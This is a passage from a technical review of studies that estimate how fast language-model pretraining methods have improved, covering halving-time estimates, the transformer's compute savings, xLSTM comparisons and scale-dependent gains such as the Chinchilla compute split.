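The choice of confidence level affects the abstract's claim that progress is substantially faster than Moore's law, under which hardware performance doubles in about 24 months. The whole 90% interval is below 24 months, but the 95% interval reaches 24.6 months, so at that level the pooled data cannot quite exclude a rate as slow as Moore's law. The preferred formula's interval excludes it at both confidence levels.

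Most of the NeurIPS version's robustness checks give faster rates than eight months:

| Change to the preferred fit | Halving time (months) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Estimating the irreducible loss | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| Allowing for related errors within a paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |
| Using only models trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 |

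In the first version, the first three of these checks gave between 8.0 and 8.8 months. Correcting the data therefore moved these estimates by two to four months, and the headline figure stayed at "about eight months" because it is now based on the pooled result. All these estimates lie within one another's intervals, so the data give little reason to prefer eight months to six.

Ho and colleagues got a much worse result in one check, where they counted every pass through the training text and assumed a single pass if a paper did not report the number. The first version of this fit gave a halving time of 9.1 months, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 16.9. With the corrected data, it gave 1.7 months, with an interval of −7.3 to 20.2, so it showed no statistically significant progress. They doubt this way of counting because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes, and a model learns much less from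 later passes than from the first few.

### Why the data leave so much room

Compute and publication date rose together. Suppose, in an invented example, that every model used four times as much compute as those of the year before and that the loss fell by 0.12 a year. The fit has to divide this fall between the extra compute and the better methods. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so the division depends on how much each doubling of compute lowers the loss:

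| Fall in loss per doubling of compute | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall left for better methods | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 6 months |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 12 months |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 30 months |

All three rows describe the same models equally well. Researchers can distinguish between the rows in the real dataset only because some recent models are small and some older ones were large for their time. In its own summary, Epoch AI lists this overlap among the study's main limitations.

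The early part of the trend includes few models, and the earliest one with known training compute dates from 2014. These few old scores strongly influence the slope, so the estimate changes when random resampling leaves some of them out or repeats others.

The scores are noisy, partly because some models trained on leaked test text. Ho and colleagues checked what each model had trained on and found that around 85% had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, and about 2% had trained on neither. The remaining models, roughly one in eight, had trained on the test text as well. Excluding them changed the estimate only from 6.1 to 5.7 months, so leakage does not seem to drive the result.

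The fit on non-transformer models alone used about half the data, which helps explain its wide 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. The NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months.

These intervals are easy to misread because a halving time near zero means extremely rapid change, not a lack of progress. As progress slows, the halving time grows without limit, and if methods get slightly worse, it becomes a large negative number. The interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months therefore includes methods that improve several thousandfold a year and methods that deteriorate just as fast. With so wide a range, the central estimate of 8.8 months does not confirm the main result.

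### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

According to a naive extrapolation in both versions of the paper, better pretraining methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. The period starts in 2014 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from that year.

A halving time of 8.4 months gives a factor of 7,400 over nine years, not 22,000. Because 22,000 is about 2^14.4, it requires 14.4 halvings in nine years, or one every 7.5 months, which is the pooled estimate in the NeurIPS version. But the March 2024 version already included the 22,000 figure, and its pooled estimate of 7.8 months would give only about 15,000. Neither version shows the calculation, and the difference may come from rounding or a slightly longer period. Shortening the halving time from 8.4 to 7.5 months is enough to triple the total.

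Gundlach and colleagues later repeat the 22,000-fold figure with different dates, describing it as the gain between 2012 and 2023. Over those eleven years, a saving of that size would mean a halving time of just over nine months.

Ho and colleagues point out that they do not directly observe a saving of 22,000 times, or even 10,000 times, in their dataset. They could hardly have done so, because models in 2014 were trained with too little compute. If a 2023 model used 10^18 FLOP, a saving of 22,000 times would require a 2014 model with the same loss that used 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The large LSTM that Zaremba and colleagues trained in 2014 used about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a million times less.

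The observed savings are much smaller. Later models that matched an earlier one needed 5 to 100 times less compute between 2019 and 2023. The paper calls these savings yearly, but they must be totals, since even a fivefold saving each year would mean a halving time of about five months, and the paper reports 6 to 15. A halving time of 8.4 months predicts a saving of about 50 times over four years, so these comparisons are compatible with the main estimate. They do not test the remaining factor of several hundred that takes the total to 22,000.

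The NeurIPS version repeats this exercise with different reference models. The halving time is 11.7 months for models that match Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for those that match ALiBi, another transformer. Both times are longer than the pooled estimate but within its interval. GPT-2 and Gopher, which gave 5.9 and 6.9 months in the first version, no longer appear.

Applying the 22,000-fold saving to a small model shows how far it goes beyond the evidence. If the saving held there, a developer in 2023 could match the 2014 LSTM's perplexity of 78.4 on PTB with about 9 × 10^11 FLOP, enough to train a model with 390,000 parameters on 390,000 tokens. With PTB's 10,000-word vocabulary, storing 39 numbers for each word would use up all the parameters. Ho and colleagues say their work provides no compelling evidence that modern methods allow extremely small models to match much larger ones.

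They are more careful in their charts of the resources needed to match GPT-2 and Chinchilla, which only cover parameter and training token counts within a factor of 1,000 of the real model's. They consider the formula unreliable beyond that range.

The extrapolation also assumes that each improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growth in compute, rather than a steady flow of new methods, may explain most of the measured gain. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, describes the eight-month figure as mostly an artifact of how it was estimated.

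### The shares of compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues compare the 22,000-fold gain with the growth in physical compute. They take a doubling time of about six months from earlier research and estimate that physical compute has grown around a million-fold since 2014. Doubling exactly every six months for nine years would give only 260,000-fold growth, and a million-fold requires doubling every 5.4 months, so the million-fold figure is also approximate. Multiplying the two gains gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of the increase, which the paper describes as slightly under two-thirds.

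The paper's other method estimates how much of the fall in predicted perplexity between particular pairs of models came from each cause. The effects overlap, so the split depends on which cause is counted first. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 50, better methods alone to 70, and both together to 35. If compute is counted first, it gets credit for 50 points and methods for 15. If methods are counted first, they get 30 points and compute gets 35. A Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, is a cause's average credit over all possible orders. In this invented example, compute gets 42.5 of the 65 points, or 65%, and better methods get the other 35%.

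The table shows the result for the step from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3. "Efficiency" means better use of the same number of parameters or amount of text.

| Version | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| NeurIPS | 50.2% | 26.0% | Omitted (almost always 0%) | 24.4% |

Scaling's estimated share of the gains is 81% in the first version and 76% in the second. The paper summarizes the gains as 60 to 95% from scaling and 5 to 40% from algorithms. These ranges are the spread across twelve pairs of models, not confidence intervals, and all the shares use only the central estimates of the fit. In the first version, scaling's share ranges from 59% for the step from the 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM to 95% for the step from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2. The NeurIPS version keeps the range of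 60 to 95%, although the lowest share in its table is 57%. Ho and colleagues call the new table illustrative.

Most of these shares are higher than the 58% from the growth rates, probably partly because most of the pairs end with very large models, whose compute grew faster than the general trend. From Zaremba's LSTM in 2014 to GPT-3 in 2020, training compute grew by a factor of about 16 million, doubling roughly every three months rather than the general trend's six. Also, the shares for the pairs divide up a fall in perplexity, while the 58% comes from dividing up doublings of effective compute.

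Ho and colleagues say that the Shapley analysis weakly supports the conclusion that compute mattered more than algorithms. The growth rates support that conclusion even less firmly than the 58% suggests. If physical compute doubled every six months, algorithms would account for 30% of the increase in effective compute with a halving time of 14.3 months, and 57% with a halving time of 4.5 months. At 6.1 months, the NeurIPS version's estimate from its preferred formula, algorithms and compute would have contributed almost equally.

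## How much compute the transformer saves

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Published figures for its compute savings range from about 3-fold to more than 60-fold, largely because researchers compared it with different older systems on different tasks.

### Recurrence and attention

A recurrent network such as the LSTM has to fit everything it uses from earlier in the text into a memory of fixed size.

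A transformer keeps separate vectors for every earlier token. At each position, an operation called attention takes a weighted average of them. The network first computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Then

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √*d*) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of a key. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

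Suppose a model is predicting the word after "The cat drank milk because it", and *d* is 4. Suppose also that the query for "it" has a dot product of 6 with the key for "cat", 2 with the key for "milk" and 0 with its own key. Dividing by √4 gives 3, 1 and 0. If the other words are ignored, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the result is close to the value vector for "cat".

In a language model, a mask sets the attention weights for later tokens to zero, so that the model cannot use the tokens it is being trained to predict. The weighted average does not depend on word order, so the network also adds a signal for each token's position. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

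Vaswani and colleagues compare the two kinds of layer for a text of *n* tokens and vectors of width *w*, leaving out constant factors:

| | Recurrent layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | *n* × *w*² | *n*² × *w* |
| Steps that must follow one another | *n* | A fixed number |
| Longest path between two tokens | *n* | A fixed number |

The short path helps networks learn connections between distant words because the signal passes through fewer steps. Whether attention also saves compute depends on the length of the text. At a width of 512, the attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as the recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but twice as many for 1,024 tokens.

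### Fewer operations or faster training

An LSTM cannot process token 500 until it has finished token 499, which leaves much of a GPU idle. A transformer can process every position of a training text at once. This shortens the training run without reducing the number of operations, so it does not count as a saving in the estimates discussed here.

Training can get faster without using fewer operations. FlashAttention computes the same attention result in less time by moving less data in and out of a GPU's main memory. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added it to a transformer with about 110 million parameters. Training time fell from 484 to 320 minutes, but the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss did not change.

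*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train recurrent networks in less time, though with more arithmetic. The method starts with a guess for all the network's memory states, checks how far each one is from what the previous state implies, and corrects them all together. Three rounds of this were enough for the paper's networks. Within a round, the number of consecutive steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so 1,024 tokens need about 10. The method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple token-by-token version.

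Faster training may still have contributed to progress by making much larger runs practical. Ho and colleagues point out that their estimate of the transformer's benefit would not include this, because they attribute the gains from larger runs to compute.

### The estimate from historical scores

To estimate the saving, Ho and colleagues added one term to their formula. For a transformer, the predicted loss is

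L = σ(γ) × (A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β)

where σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ), which is always between 0 and 1. For every other design the multiplier is 1. They fitted this to 103 transformers and 127 other models, and found that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 7.0%. Since the formula sets the irreducible loss to zero, the cut applies to the whole loss. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.86, and the perplexity from 20.1 to 17.5.

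The compute-equivalent gain is how many times less training compute a transformer needs to match the older design. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the estimated gain was 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At 10^22 FLOP it was 6.6. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold gain equals two years of progress, and the interval corresponds to about 14 months to almost four years.

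A small cut in loss is worth this much because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^−k, the saving from a proportional cut *r* is

(1 / (1 − *r*))^(1/k)

The 4.6% cut and the 7.2-fold gain are consistent if each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about 1.6%. Lowering the loss by 4.6% then takes 2.85 doublings, or 2^2.85 = 7.2 times as much compute. The table shows the result for the steeper curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to transformers.

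| Fall in loss per doubling of compute | Saving from a 3.0% cut | Saving from a 4.6% cut | Saving from a 7.0% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (implied by Ho and colleagues) | 3.6-fold | 7.2-fold | 21-fold |
| 3.4% (Kaplan and colleagues) | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.3-fold |

The 7.2-fold figure therefore depends as much on the slope of the curve as on the transformer's advantage in loss. Uncertainty about the slope explains why the interval's upper end is 45.7 rather than 21.

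The added term assumes the same percentage cut in compute at every scale, so it cannot capture an advantage that appears only in large models. Most of the transformers are also newer than most of the LSTMs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the design from everything else that improved over the same years. With the term included, the fit's central coefficients imply that the remaining methods halved the required compute about every six months, faster than the 8.4 months without the term, even though removing the transformer's contribution should leave slower progress. The coefficients are very uncertain, so this mainly indicates that the transformer's contribution cannot be reliably separated from that of other methods with these data.

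### Comparisons on translation

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the transformer directly with older designs on English-to-French translation. Their baseline was Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014 that took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total and matched Seq2Seq's translation quality after about 20% of its training, so the saving was

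4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61.

They held only the task and the quality constant, so the 61-fold figure also includes three years of other improvements in translation systems. They found a saving of only 9-fold over GNMT, a newer recurrent system from Google.

Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. They did not measure this themselves but took it from the training costs that Vaswani and colleagues had published. Both ends of their range use an ensemble of convolutional networks as the baseline, so neither compares the transformer with a recurrent network. (They also describe the lower figure as English-to-French, but it comes from English-to-German.)

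In the published figures, how much compute the transformer saves depends heavily on which older system it is compared with. The table compares older systems with the smaller transformer on English-to-German translation. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and higher scores are better.

| System | Type | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to the transformer |
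|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 1 |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 2.9 |
| GNMT | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 7.0 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | Convolutional | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 23 |
| GNMT ensemble | Recurrent | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 55 |

Using an ensemble as the baseline raises the ratio about eightfold, because building an ensemble meant training several models to gain one or two BLEU points. But all four ratios understate the compute saved at equal quality, since the transformer scored higher than every older system.

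These figures also depend on both the number of operations and how fully the chips were used. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU. If the chips ran below that speed, the estimate is too high. The smaller transformer had 65 million parameters and processed about 2.5 billion tokens in each language, so the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives about 10^18 FLOP, less than a third of the published figure. The older systems ran on other chips, so similar errors in their figures may not cancel out when the systems are compared.

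### Comparisons on language modelling

Translation systems work on single sentences, but a language model may have thousands of tokens of context. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same 1,024-token context, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well.

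The transformer's measured advantage will therefore be small in a test on short passages and much larger in one that averages over thousands of tokens. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, and they acknowledge that longer tests might favour the transformer more.

Kaplan and colleagues did not convert the gap into compute, and a comparison at equal parameter counts does not safely replace one at equal compute. For example, they tested a transformer that uses the same parameters several times for each token. It did slightly better than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse at equal compute.

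Gundlach and colleagues compared the compute that LSTMs and transformers need, and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. They write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the switch to transformers. That figure seems to be the 61-fold result for translation that Ho and colleagues quote from Hernandez and Brown. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold.

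The estimated saving also depends on how well researchers tune the older design, the LSTM. Gábor Melis and colleagues showed in 2017 that a carefully tuned LSTM outperformed newer recurrent designs. If the LSTMs in the historical data were less carefully tuned than the transformers, some of the transformer's apparent advantage comes from better tuning.

It also matters which transformer represents the new design. In their own experiments, Sanderson and colleagues trained only transformers, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each on web text. Within each size they kept the operations per step constant and counted the steps needed to match the baseline's final loss. These were the gains:

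| Change to the baseline | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings, a newer way to represent word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

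The original transformer already had layer normalization but not rotary embeddings, so a comparison that uses a modern transformer counts later improvements as part of the 2017 design. The sparse attention result for the larger model is doubtful, because its lowest loss of 3.418 was well below the baseline's 3.542 and should have given a gain above 1.

### Is attention the source of the gain?

If attention itself were responsible for the saving, modern networks without it should need more compute than transformers to reach the same loss. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* using xLSTM, a recurrent design descended from the LSTM. Its memory update allows parallel training, and its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text. They trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters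 and training compute from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Both designs used the same filtered web text, tokenizer and training recipe, mostly with a context of 8,192 tokens.

The xLSTM models reached a lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget. xLSTM uses fewer operations to combine information from different tokens, so the same budget allows a larger model. At the same size, xLSTM models did not predict much better than transformers when both had the best balance of parameters and training text.

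This advantage depends on the long context. Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that comparing tokens with one another adds a fraction *n*/(12*w*) to a transformer's other operations, where *n* is the context length and *w* is the model's width. At a width of 1,024, that is 8% for a context of 1,024 tokens and 67% for 8,192. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule omits these added operations, so Beck and colleagues counted each design's operations in detail. Much of xLSTM's advantage would disappear under the simpler rule.

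The comparison may favour xLSTM somewhat. Both architectures used a training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, and one tuned for transformers might have narrowed the gap. The baseline was also a standard transformer, without the forms of attention that some developers use to save compute.

Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, stayed closer to the old designs. They simplified the LSTM and the GRU, a related recurrent network, to make their parallel method practical, and trained versions with 7 billion parameters that reached perplexity comparable to that of transformers of similar size. The result is weaker evidence about compute, because they matched the models by size and their method adds operations.

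Hybrid designs use attention in some layers and a less compute-intensive recurrent operation in others. Beck and colleagues cite 2024 work in which such hybrids improved on pure transformers, and they suggest combining xLSTM with attention as a next step.

Attention is therefore not necessary for a low loss at a given compute budget. The saving over a 2017 LSTM is still real, because the new recurrent networks are very different from the old ones. xLSTM, for example, alternates its memory layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does. Much of the historical gain probably came from this structure, better training recipes and better use of distant text, which attention was an early way to achieve.

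Average loss may also hide a remaining advantage of attention. A recurrent memory has a fixed size, so it can lose a name or number from thousands of tokens earlier that a transformer could still look up. Few tokens depend on such details, so these failures may barely change the average loss. Beck and colleagues did not test their models on tasks that require recalling such details.

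## Gains that grow with scale, and whether one rate exists

In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. This does not seem to fit Ho and colleagues' main formula, which assumes the same proportional saving at every scale. If other important improvements also save more at larger scales, some of the measured progress comes from the growth of compute, and the rate depends on which old method and how much compute a researcher uses for the comparison.

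### Parallel and diverging curves

On a log-log plot of reducible loss against training compute, a power law is a straight line, and a larger exponent makes it steeper. If an old and a new method have the same exponent, their lines are parallel and the improvement is scale-free. If the new method's exponent is larger, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the compute saving grows with scale.

In an invented example, the old method's reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.05, the new method's is proportional to C^−0.06, and the lines cross at 10^18 FLOP. With 1,000 times that compute, the new method divides its reducible loss by 1,000^0.06, or 1.51. The old method needs 1,000^(0.06/0.05), or about 4,000, times the compute at the crossing point to do the same. The gain is therefore about 4. In general,

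gain = (C/C0)^(b/a − 1)

where C is the new method's compute, C0 is the compute at which the lines cross, and a and b are the old and new exponents.

| New method's compute (FLOP) | Old method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.0 × 10^15 | 0.4 |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16 |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10^16 FLOP would conclude that it was worse and might abandon it.

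Gains can also shrink with scale. Filtering training data helps small runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, according to evidence cited in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. With enough compute, unfiltered data may work best.

Ho and colleagues warned against relying on their 22,000-fold extrapolation, noting that some tokenizers and hyperparameter settings may stop helping as models grow, and that recent innovations may do little for small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sorts algorithms into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones, partly by whether they appeared only in the largest models. That evidence is indirect, since developers can have other reasons for using a method only in large models. Training models with the old and new methods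 at several scales is a better test.

### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments. They trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Using AdamW instead of SGD as the optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
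| Using RMSNorm, a simpler kind of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Changing the learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

Newer activation functions, which are the simple non-linear steps inside the network, and newer ways to represent word order also gave small gains.

Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute. But the gains overlapped, and the finished transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. One possible reason for the overlap is that several of the changes make training more stable, so each helps less when the others are already in place.

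The first version of the paper, from November 2025, also measured the combined effect of changes made to transformers after 2017. Forethought reports that the product of their separate gains was 3.5, but together the changes gave a gain of only 1.3. According to the revised version of November 2026, measuring this gap from individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7.

For three other kinds of improvement, which are difficult to test in small runs, Gundlach and colleagues relied on published results:

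- Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. This lets a developer add parameters without a proportional increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 2-fold.
- Better tokenizers get a gain of 1.68, based on a study in which an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by 68%.
- Better data get at most 3-fold, because most common web datasets in a large comparison differed by no more than that in efficiency. The researchers who made the comparison reported a 10-fold gain for their own dataset.

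These three gains multiply to about 10. Together with the measured 7.9, they give a saving of about 80-fold in small runs, far less than 22,000-fold. The estimate for data may be too low. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a 12-fold gain from better data between 2019 and 2025 at 10^19 FLOP, although they compared benchmark scores instead of loss.

### Training LSTMs and transformers at several scales

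Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether larger runs would show larger gains. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on web text. One series used a modern transformer, and another used what they call a Retro Transformer, which has an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. They tuned each design's learning rate with equal effort, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

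The lines for the modern and Retro transformers were almost parallel, so the later changes gave about the same gain at every scale tested. The same was true of the two optimizers. But the LSTM's line was clearly less steep, with an exponent of 0.067 against 0.093 for the transformer. Ten times the compute cut the LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and the transformer's by 19%.

| Point of comparison | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity | Transformer's gain |
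|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier target | 3.4 | 5.3 | 200 | 7.9 |
| Harder target | 2.5 | 4.4 | 81 | 29 |
| Compute levels of 2017 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 77 (extrapolated) |

With these exponents, the gain grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the exponent is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies that found little difference between architectures or optimizers. But they also cite a 2021 study of speech data by Droppo and Elibol, in which transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs.

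### Dividing compute between parameters and text

Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and training data is another scale-dependent improvement. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should increase in equal proportion.

The two rules differ more as compute budgets grow. Under Kaplan's rule, parameters grow in proportion to C^0.73 and tokens to C^0.27, where C is compute. If compute grows 1,000-fold, the model becomes 155 times as large but trains on only 6.5 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's rule, both grow about 32-fold. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a fixed-length warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises.

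Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They put Kaplan's values for N and D into this formula and worked out how much compute the best division would need to reach the same loss. Their result gives these approximate savings:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0-fold |
| 10^21 | 1.8-fold |
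| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7-fold |
| 10^24 | 18-fold |

The change only requires choosing a different model size and dataset, but its value depends strongly on scale. At 10^19 FLOP, the two rules do equally well.

Ho and colleagues estimated their two- to fourfold saving by comparing the lowest loss that each scaling law predicts for a given budget. The saving was 1.75-fold at GPT-2's scale and 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Gundlach and colleagues' formula would give a saving of about 26-fold for PaLM's compute.

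The smaller estimate is probably closer to what developers gained in practice. For GPT-3's compute budget, Gundlach and colleagues' version of Kaplan's rule recommends about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula implies a compute saving of about 3-fold over OpenAI's split, compared with 11-fold over the recommended one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule the developers of many models followed.

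### Adding up the gains at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues estimated total progress by extending their fitted lines to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. They then combined the result with the smaller gains, which they reduced to allow for overlap.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
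| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the other small changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share is measured in doublings. Switching from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of the doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

The share due to each of those two changes is less certain than their combined share. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers only with a suitable amount of text, then calculated how much worse they would have done under Kaplan's rule. If a poor split of compute between model size and text hurt developers less than this calculation assumes, the transformer accounts for more of the 88%.

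A 3,360-fold saving from 2012 to 2023 would mean that the required compute halved about every 11 months. That is 6.5 times smaller than a 22,000-fold saving. Better tokenizers and data could close most of the gap by multiplying the saving by up to 5, but Gundlach and colleagues left them out because the estimates were too uncertain.

But this near-agreement is weak support for either figure, because Ho and colleagues' original confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months is compatible with any saving from about 600-fold to several hundred million-fold over eleven years.

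### Why the rate depends on the old method

Gundlach and colleagues use these results to question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with a particular old one at a particular amount of compute.
2. For some important changes, including the one from LSTM to transformer, the gain grows with compute.
3. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year.
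4. The gain over the old method therefore rises every year, even if nobody discovers anything new.
5. A newer method whose curve is parallel to that of current models would show no such rise, so the measured rate depends on the choice of old method.

The first version of the paper illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last. Their gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2-fold, a growth rate of zero. Someone could therefore keep measuring rapid progress over LSTMs long after researchers had stopped improving the transformer.

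The argument is valid, but its practical importance depends on how much the gains grow in large runs. Treating mixture-of-experts as a case of zero growth is questionable. Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains than Gundlach and colleagues assume, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. If either is right, mixture-of-experts models would also appear to improve steadily over ordinary transformers without any new discovery, which strengthens the general argument.

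A rate can still be useful if researchers state what they held fixed. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares two rates for 2017 to 2025. If compute grows as it did historically, the total gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold, a doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from a single switch to the transformer, so even the slower rate does not describe steady progress.

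The fixed-compute rate is more relevant to a small developer whose budget isn't growing, or to a law that caps the size of training runs. Forethought argues that such a cap would stay effective for longer than one would expect from the usual estimate of threefold progress a year. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers with the most compute benefit most from scale-dependent improvements.

### Small runs and one LSTM

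The experiments support the claim that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least in small models. They provide much weaker evidence about how large that advantage was in 2023.

In the settings listed in the first version, each scaling run used 40 training tokens per parameter. A transformer with 29 million parameters would then take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. The estimate for 2023 extends the lines to 65,000 times as much compute, which is still well below what the largest models of the period used. DeepMind's Gopher had already used about 44 times more in 2021.

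Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a large range of compute. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, the transformer's gain grows about 87-fold when compute grows 100,000-fold. Raising the LSTM's exponent to 0.070 cuts that growth to 44-fold. The exponents also depend on the assumed irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9, while other studies they cite found values from about 1.7 to 2.0. The smallest models provide little information about the irreducible loss because their own losses are so far above this range.

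The total for 2023 fell from 6,930-fold in the first version, whose largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters, to 3,360-fold in the revised version, which includes LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

They enlarged the LSTM baseline by widening its single layer, whereas their transformers became both wider and deeper. They used one layer because a two-layer LSTM did worse at the smallest and largest sizes they tried and had a less steep curve. That does not show that one layer would still be best at 1,000 times the size. They also acknowledge that better hyperparameters might narrow the gap or change the exponents, and that they found very little research on scaling LSTMs. In 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues retuned LSTMs and showed how much a neglected baseline can improve.

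Some choices may have made the transformer's advantage look too small. The first version lists training passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fell behind mainly on tokens later in a long passage. The LSTM also had a modern optimizer and a suitable amount of text for its size, neither of which a developer in 2012 would have used.

The 352-fold figure also compares transformers with a hypothetical system, because nobody trained LSTMs of this kind with anything like 10^22 FLOP. Researchers would probably have changed the LSTM before training it with that much compute, and xLSTM shows that a redesigned recurrent network can perform about as well as transformers at that scale.

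### Measuring every few months

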